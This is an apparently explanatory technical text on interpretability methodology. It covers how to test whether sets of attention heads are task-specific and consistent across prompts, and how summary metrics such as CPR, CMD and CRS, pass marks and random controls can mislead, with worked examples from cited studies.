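We could also keep the heads fixed and compare Δ(A,A) with the damage that removing them does to other tasks, Δ(B,A). Averaged over the whole grid, the two comparisons give the same result, but they can differ for a single task. If addition is so fragile that removing any set of heads ruins it, its own heads will seem specific to it when we test their removal on sturdier tasks. Comparing different sets of heads on addition avoids this error, but removing a larger set can do more damage simply because it contains more heads.

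For circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks, the gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. For circuits of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros gave a similar contrast, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and 36.1 and 30.7 points for circuits of neurons.

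The RelP average combines models with very different gaps, 13 to 14 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

One cause of the small gaps is that the circuits share many components. Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two task-specific parts, using only components that appeared for every prompt. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task-specific part usually harmed other tasks at least as much as its own. But removing the part specific to addition eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, so some components are task-specific even at this coarse level.

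These results don't transfer directly to sets of heads alone. Nearly all the components in the EAP-IG circuits of the Gemma models are MLP blocks, and a model that has lost most of its MLP blocks will probably fail at any task. More than half of the components in the Llama and Qwen circuits are heads, but the researchers removed them together with the MLP blocks, so losing the blocks could have caused most of the damage. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their removal tests because replacing the output of just the first one in GPT-2 small made the model fail every task.

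### Other tasks under the same intervention

Testing the same heads on other tasks is the most common check for specificity. Elhelo and Geva (2024) used it in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, on heads they had identified without running the model. From a head's weights, they computed which words it would promote for each input word. A head scores highly for the country-capital relation if it would promote "Paris" for "France", "Cairo" for "Egypt", and so on. They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads in order, up to 150 in most models, and compared this with zeroing random heads. They also tested the model on up to five control tasks. The table gives accuracies for Pythia 12B.

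| Relation | Intact | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, intact | Control tasks, without relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |

The capital-city heads seem highly specific to their task, but disabling the heads for comparatives ("fast" to "faster") also considerably reduces performance on other tasks. In the Llama 3.1 models, performance often fell less, but for nine of 11 relations it still fell more than in both controls.

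Elhelo and Geva chose the control tasks by two rules. First, the model's accuracy on the control task had to be within 20 percentage points of its accuracy on the target task, which is sensible because accuracy that is already low can't fall much further. Second, fewer than 15% of the target task's heads could also be heads for the control task. This second rule excludes the tasks whose accuracy was most likely to drop. The results show that the model doesn't need these heads for everything, but not how many other tasks depend on them. Li and Subramani avoided this problem by comparing every pair of their six tasks.

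Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues combine the damage to the target task and to other tasks in a single number. Let Y be the mean logit difference, measured on the intact model, after replacing the outputs of the top ℓ heads, or after replacing those of all heads. The replacement values come from prompts with a different answer. Then

kill(ℓ) = (Y intact − Y without the top ℓ heads) / (Y intact − Y without any heads)

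net(ℓ) = min(1, kill(ℓ)) − mean over other tasks j of max(0, killⱼ(ℓ))

The formula for net caps kill at 1, so a set of heads scores no higher for doing more damage than removing every head would. It also counts an improvement on another task as zero damage, because the improvement would otherwise offset damage to other tasks in the mean. Suppose kill is 0.8 on the target task and 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 on four others. The mean damage to the others is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.15, so net is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65.

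They measured both for sets of up to about 25 heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, two-digit addition, copying from a repeated sequence, and tracking which object is in which box. The removal scores in the previous section are averages of kill, and the table adds the corresponding averages of net.

| Ranking method | Mean kill | Mean net | Lowest net for any model and task |
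|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sets, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact removal of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

Kill minus net is the average damage to other tasks. For the first two methods it is 0.17, about a quarter of the damage to the target task. So small sets of heads can be much more specific to one task than the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that Li and Subramani tested.

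A set of heads can also have high kill without being specific. On Qwen3-1.7B, EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative for three. Its top-ranked heads also overlapped more between tasks than those from exact removal, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.28 compared with 0.12.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports task-specific heads. In five model variants, removing the top five heads for a capability such as mathematics, code or rhyming substantially reduced performance on that capability and left general language ability largely intact. Some of the models also have a few "universal heads" that affect several tasks.

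Huang, by contrast, could not establish specificity in GPT-2 small. Removing the copying heads lowered the log-probability of correct answers by about 0.41 on copying and 0.27 on addition. The difference of 0.139 was larger than for most random sets of heads, but not clearly so (p = 0.078), and it fell to 0.056 in a rerun with more prompts (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which may be why they affect both tasks. The same test did find specificity in the smaller DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001). Addition is also an awkward control for GPT-2 small because the model answers none of the problems correctly, so Huang would have missed the damage by measuring only accuracy.

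### New wordings and inputs

A set of heads may account for performance on the prompts used to find it but not on the task more generally. One way to check is to search for the important components on each prompt separately and see how often the same ones recur. Li and Subramani call this consistency and measure it by

reuse = (1/n) Σ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, S is the task's circuit, and n is the number of prompts. With S defined as the components that recur in at least half of the prompts, median reuse was 88.6% under EAP-IG and 78.4% under RelP. For circuits of neurons it was only 3.9% and 4.5%. The coarse circuits are thus consistent but not specific, and the neuron circuits are specific but not consistent.

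High reuse can be trivial, because circuits can't differ much if every prompt's circuit contains nearly all of the model's MLP blocks. Recurring parts may also respond to the sentence template rather than to the information that determines the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers examined features extracted from the residual stream by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. When they removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the Mary-and-John prompts, accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts.

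Low overlap doesn't prove that the model solves the new prompts differently, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model sees five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and must then repeat the target. The researchers made five word sets, one from each of four frequency ranges and one from a mixture of all four. They searched for a circuit of edges three times with each set in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits. Each circuit outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges, but this control is lenient because random edges need not form a connected path through the model.

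The circuits for different frequencies differed, but so did circuits from repeated searches with the same frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, the mean Jaccard index was 0.366 between frequency ranges and 0.385 within one. To test whether the differences affected accuracy, Makou and colleagues started from the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy almost as much on the other words (73.3 percentage points) as on the words used to find the added edges (75.6 points).

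Circuits transferred better from rarer words to common words than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while those found on common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits, which probably explains the difference.

To test whether a set of heads generalises, we should therefore measure its effect on the new prompts and check whether a new search finds the same heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports a test of this kind, in which removing Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics heads harmed performance on both word problems and plain arithmetic.

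Testing whole heads can miss differences in which of their connections the model uses. When Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A set of heads includes all of their connections, so it may transfer to new prompts even if the model uses different connections on those prompts.

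### Two interpretations of shared heads

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when several tasks depend on the same heads. One view is that we learn little about any particular task from a high figure for such heads. A model may need a component for addition only because it needs that component for everything, much as a computer needs its power supply. Li and Subramani's results give some support to this view. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six of their tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of those heads attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, so it probably contributes little information about the task.

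The other view is that models reuse general operations, such as finding a relevant word and copying it, and that shared heads help explain how the model does each task. Merullo and colleagues (2024), whose work Li and Subramani discuss, found that the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Both tasks require the model to select a word from the prompt, so a shared procedure is plausible. The other two shared heads in Llama 3.2 3B fit this view better than the first. One of them directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in Mary-and-John sentences. Each share is higher than that of 97% of the model's heads, which suggests that this head collects whatever information the task requires.

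Tasks may share heads because those heads perform a general operation, or because the model uses them for most text. Overlap alone can't distinguish these explanations, but removing the shared heads can help. If the heads perform a general operation, removing them should hurt performance most on tasks that need it and little on tasks that don't. If the model uses them for most text, ordinary text prediction should get worse too. The control tasks should therefore include some that plausibly need the operation and some that don't, and the researcher should sort them into these groups before seeing the results.

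In experiments that restore performance by patching in head activations, changing those activations is a more informative control than removing the heads. Head (L16, H25) signals "cities" for one task and "companies" for another, so removing it could harm both tasks and make the head look unspecific. But if capital-city answers recover only with the "cities" signal, the recovery still depends on information about that task.

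## Comparing figures between set sizes and between studies

A recovery fraction applies to a head set of a particular size. Suppose two selection methods each rank the same 80 candidate heads. We isolate the top 10, 20, 40 and 80 heads of each ranking and compute faithfulness for each set.

| Heads kept | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
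| Ranking B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 160% | 100% |

With 10 heads, A is far ahead, but with 20, B is ahead. With 40, B has the higher percentage, but A is closer to the full model's behaviour. A researcher who tested only one size could reach any of these conclusions. If one curve were closer to 100% at every size, its ranking would be better by this test, but when the curves cross, we have to decide which sizes matter.

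Differences in set size also make published figures hard to compare. If 10 heads recover 50% of task performance in one paper and 40 heads recover 80% in another, we can't tell which selection method is better, because the first method's top 40 might recover 95% or 55%. A hand-built set, such as the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit, gives a figure for only one set size, so the fair comparison is with the top 26 heads of a ranking, tested in the same way.

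### The area under the curve and the area between the curve and 1

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, reduces a curve to one number in two ways. Both use faithfulness measured on the logit difference, with the floor taken from paired prompts that have a different answer.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, with size as a share of the whole pool. Higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. We can approximate both by cutting the area into strips and multiplying each strip's width by the average height at its two ends. For ranking B, the strips have widths of 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50%:

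CPR = 0.125 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.5 × 1.3 = 1.04

CMD = 0.125 × 1 + 0.125 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.41

Ranking A has a CPR of 0.80 and a CMD of 0.20. Ranking B is therefore better by CPR, and A is better by CMD. Overshoot raises CPR by adding area under the curve and worsens CMD by adding distance from 1. CPR suits finding components that help the model answer correctly, while CMD suits reproducing what the model does, including its mistakes.

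If both numbers come from the same curve, we can separate the two kinds of error:

shortfall = (CMD + 1 − CPR) / 2

overshoot = (CMD + CPR − 1) / 2

B has a shortfall of about 0.19 and an overshoot of about 0.23, while A has a shortfall of 0.20 and no overshoot. It also follows that CMD is always at least the distance between CPR and 1.

Large sets dominate both summaries because the range from 50% to 100% of the pool makes up half of the horizontal axis, even though half of a model is not a small set of components. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out that even a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near zero until half of the components are included, then rises to 1 because the full set is the full model. The triangle under that rise has an area of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

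### Results on the benchmark

The benchmark covers the Mary-and-John task, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. Its models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It includes only combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of questions correctly, which leaves 12, counting addition and subtraction separately.

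None of the benchmark's scores is for attention heads alone. A method scores either nodes (attention heads, MLP blocks and the input) or the edges between them. The benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, so an early head uses more of the size budget than a late one because it feeds more components.

In the original results, edge circuits did better than node circuits, and integrated gradients improved on plain attribution patching. Overwriting the rest of the model with values from paired prompts gave better circuits than using the other common replacement values. A fifth model was trained to contain a known circuit, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right edges. The best variant of EAP-IG ranked a true edge above a false one about 81% of the time, compared with 44% for a random ranking.

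*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives scores for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. A dash means the paper lists no score.

| Method | Unit | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Nodes | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Nodes | – | 0.76 |
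| Exact patching | Edges | – | 2.30 |
| Attribution patching (EAP) | Edges | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG | Edges | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Average of four methods (entry) | Edges | 0.03 | 2.43 |
| Edges with stable signs (entry) | Edges | 0.02 | 1.89 |

The first entry, from Mondorf and colleagues, averages the scores of three EAP variants and a method that learns which edges to prune. The second, from Nikankin and colleagues, recomputes the edge scores on resamples of the training prompts and drops edges whose effect changes sign between resamples. The averaging method did best on CPR and the filtering method on CMD, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

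The CPR and CMD columns can't describe the same circuits. EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 0.85, but the table lists 0.03. The researchers presumably built a separate series of circuits for each metric. The row therefore doesn't show that a single circuit both matches the model and greatly outperforms it.

Plain attribution patching on nodes scored between 0.26 and 0.30 in seven of the 11 columns of the full results, hardly better than a random ranking, which scores 0.25. Small differences on the multiple-choice task deserve little weight because its private test set has only 50 questions.

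By September 2026, the edge-level method from Arora and colleagues was first on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average score of 5.6; the runner-up averaged 1.95. The method learns one score per component. Each training step picks a random size k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, overwrites the rest with values from the paired prompt, and adjusts the scores to raise the logit difference. Because k varies, a single ranking has to work at every size.

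A score of 5.6 means the circuits' logit difference, measured from the floor, averages more than five times the full model's. The method achieves what it trains for, but the circuits do not closely match the model. Their CMD would average at least 4.6.

Arora and colleagues found that their method and the weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks differently but attention heads similarly. For a researcher who tests only heads, the choice between these methods may therefore matter less than the leaderboard suggests.

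### A summary that gives small sets more weight

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale:

CRS = Σ wⱼ min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

Here h(ℓⱼ) is the value of the curve at size ℓⱼ, and the weight wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on the logarithmic scale. If each size is double the last, all the weights are equal and the score is a plain average. Ranking A then has a CRS of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.85. Ranking B has a CRS of (0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75, with its 160% capped at 100%.

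The benchmark's set sizes run from 0.1% to 100% of the pool. Sets between 0.1% and 1% make up less than 1% of the area in CPR but about a third of the weight in CRS.

The summaries can therefore rank the same two curves differently. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues give an example from subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, with attention heads as the pool. One curve rises from the smallest sets, while the other stays at zero until about 1% of the pool (four or five heads) and then overshoots.

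| Curve | CPR | CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Late, with overshoot | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on CPR and narrowly better on CMD, even though CMD penalises overshoot. It loses only 0.01 of area by recovering nothing from the first 1% of the pool. By the formulas above, it has a shortfall of 0.02 and an overshoot of 0.03, while the early curve has a shortfall of 0.06. If we want to know whether a few heads account for the task, the early curve is clearly the better result, and only CRS ranks it higher.

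The cap on CRS hides overshoot, so a set that recovers 160% counts the same as one that matches the model exactly. The score also depends on the range of set sizes it is computed over. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use shares of the whole pool when isolating heads but about 1 to 25 heads when removing them, so their two scores aren't directly comparable.

On the benchmark's 12 combinations at node level, which method did better depended on the summary metric. The circuits from Arora and colleagues had higher CPR and CRS for faithfulness than those from the study's own method, which trains on sets. But they overshot so much that their mean CMD was worse, at about 0.92 compared with 0.24. In separate tests with attention heads only, the method from Arora and colleagues scored higher on faithfulness in eight of 15 combinations of model and task, but lower on removal in 12. It trains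 by overwriting everything outside the set, whereas the study's own method trains by overwriting the set itself, so each tends to do better on the test that resembles its training.

Arora and colleagues propose another alternative, compactness. It also averages over a logarithmic scale, but replaces faithfulness with the share of prompts on which the right answer has a higher logit than the paired prompt's answer. That share can't exceed 100%, so overshoot at some sizes can't offset failure at others. Like accuracy, it doesn't reflect changes too small to reverse the order of the two answers.

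### Fixed pass marks

Some researchers call a circuit faithful if it reaches a fixed percentage. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, following Hanna and colleagues, use 85% in their study of refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They compared two ways of finding a refusal circuit made of edges, and tested the circuits on 64 prompts. One method searches separately before and after a chosen layer, and the other searches the whole model at once.

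| Edges | Faithfulness, two-stage search | Faithfulness, direct search |
|---|---|---|
| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

With a passing mark of 85%, the third two-stage circuit fails and the fourth passes, although the fourth scores only 0.7 points higher. With a mark of 84%, the smallest passing circuit in the table would have 8,199 edges instead of 10,699, which is 23% fewer. None of the direct-search circuits pass at these sizes, and the last scores lower than the one before it, so a larger circuit doesn't always score higher.

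Random error makes a sharp cut-off even less meaningful. If five sets of different sizes all have a true recovery of 80%, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance that at least one set scores above 85% is about 58%. Measurements on the same prompts have correlated errors, which lowers that chance, but the chosen size still needs a test on fresh prompts.

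A circuit that passes a logit-based measure also won't necessarily pass a test on the model's written replies. A direct circuit with 21,605 edges had a logit-based faithfulness of 86.5%, but in a smaller test with 16 prompts it preserved only 75% of the gap in refusals.

Whether a circuit meets a threshold can depend even more on the experimental design. A sycophancy circuit of 9,776 edges had a faithfulness of 16.9% when isolated, but ablating it removed 101.1% of the effect, so it would fail an 85% threshold on the first test and pass it on the second.

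A pass mark can also hide partial results. In their search on strings of letters, Li and colleagues looked for head sets whose removal eliminated at least 85% of the effect and whose patching reproduced it with a score of at least 70%. When they tested heads on English reports, eight heads chosen on other English reports scored 73% and 77%, and eight chosen on symbolic prompts scored 43% and 46%. Neither set meets both marks, but both scored far above random heads from the same layers, which scored 6% and 7%. A pass mark is useful for picking circuits of comparable quality, as Hanna and colleagues did, as long as the researcher also reports the curve.

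### Three published figures side by side

The table compares the 87% for the indirect object circuit (the Mary-and-John task), the 10% to 90% for lexical task heads, and the 8.2 points for the eight evidence heads chosen on symbolic prompts.

| | Wang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 87% preserved | 10% to 90% recovered | 8.2 points lost |
| Model | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and others | Pythia-410M |
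| Design | Isolating | Restoring | Removing |
| Replacement value | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Average over informative prompts, times a factor | Zero |
| Measure | Logit difference | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Floor | Zero | Apparently 0%, on bare prompts that fail | None subtracted |
| Ceiling | Full model, 3.56 | Not stated | Intact model, 77.2% |
| Set size | 26 of 144 heads | Differs between tasks | 8 of 384 heads |
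| Comparison or control | A simpler circuit with 13 heads | Averages from a related task | Random heads from the same layers, 0.8 points |

The three figures differ in nearly every row, so we can't order them. For example, the 87% for the indirect object heads is performance preserved and the 8.2 points for the evidence heads is performance lost, so the larger number doesn't show that the indirect object heads matter more. We also can't subtract 87% from 100% and conclude that removing the indirect object circuit would lower performance by 13%. Converting the 8.2 points to a share of the model's advantage over guessing wouldn't make the two figures comparable, because it would still measure the loss from removing heads, and the evidence set has 2% of its model's heads while the indirect object set has 18%.

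Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons between studies, because the researchers kept the rest of the method the same. We can compare the circuit of 26 heads with the one of 13, averages from a task's own prompts with averages from a related task's prompts, and the evidence heads with random heads from the same layers.

Even the 10% and 90% figures for lexical task heads are hard to compare with each other, because the number of heads and the model's accuracy with a full prompt vary between tasks. Further experiments could make this and the other comparisons valid.

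| Comparison | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Two tasks for lexical task heads | Patch the same numbers of heads on both tasks with a factor of 1, and set the ceiling to the accuracy with a full prompt |
| Lexical task heads and evidence heads | Remove lexical task heads from prompts that work, using the same kind of replacement value for both sets, and compare each loss with that from random heads in the same layers |
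| Lexical task heads and the indirect object circuit | Isolate lexical task heads on full prompts, with only attention heads in the pool, and measure the logit difference |
| Evidence heads and the indirect object circuit | Choose a model that does both tasks, rank its heads for each task by one method, and remove equal numbers |

The last three reruns still compare different tasks, so they can show which task depends on fewer heads but not which selection method is better. Comparing the methods requires using both to rank heads for the same task in the same model.

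The replacement value needs particular attention because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Each paper's code usually has only one ablation method built in. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of research, was created partly for these two reasons. Studies can also use the same name for measures they calculate differently. Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as an average of ratios for individual prompts, while Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues define it as a ratio of averages.

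### How the control changes with set size

Controls vary between studies as much as the main figures do. In a preliminary test in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), ablating one chosen head of a model with seven billion parameters lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 68.8% to 1.4%. Ablating three random heads from early layers, one at a time, changed accuracy by −1.2, +1.8 and −45.4 points. The mean loss of 14.9 points isn't close to any of the three results. Since one of the random heads also caused a large loss, such a loss from an early head isn't unusual enough to single out the chosen one.

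With three random heads, the smallest possible p-value by the formula given earlier is 1/4, and at least 19 are needed to reach 0.05. The researchers draw no conclusion from their test and recommend using 10 to 20 random heads for each band of layers. They also recommend checking whether the model still writes answers in the right format, since an ablation that garbles its output would lower accuracy without affecting its ability to do the mathematics.

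Large sets create the opposite problem, because they leave too few heads for a fair control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 2.8B. The group contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so any control set with the same number of heads in each layer must overlap it. The paper's control set shares 222 heads with the group, and ablating it destroys 90.5% of the ability under test. A large loss from ablating the group therefore couldn't show that its heads are special. A recovery curve should have a control curve beside it, but the comparison loses its meaning at sizes where the two sets have to overlap.

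### What to report with a percentage

Each item in this list guards against a specific error.

| Report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Whether the experiment restores, removes or isolates the heads, and what else is in the pool | Concluding that the model needs heads that can merely restore performance, or that heads suffice alone when MLP blocks are still running |
| The replacement value, the prompts it comes from, and any scaling factor | Attributing a difference in method to a difference between heads |
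| The floor, intervention and ceiling scores, with the measure and an interval | Taking a large share of a tiny or uncertain gap for a large effect |
| The curve over several set sizes, without clipping | Ranking head sets by one convenient size, or counting overshoot as a perfect match |
| Which prompts served to choose the heads, the size and the settings, and which to test them | Counting lucky selections as recovery |
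| The number of random control sets, how they match the chosen heads, and the spread of their effects | Treating damage that other heads would also cause as special |
| The effect of the same intervention on other tasks | Calling heads specific to a task when the model needs them for everything |
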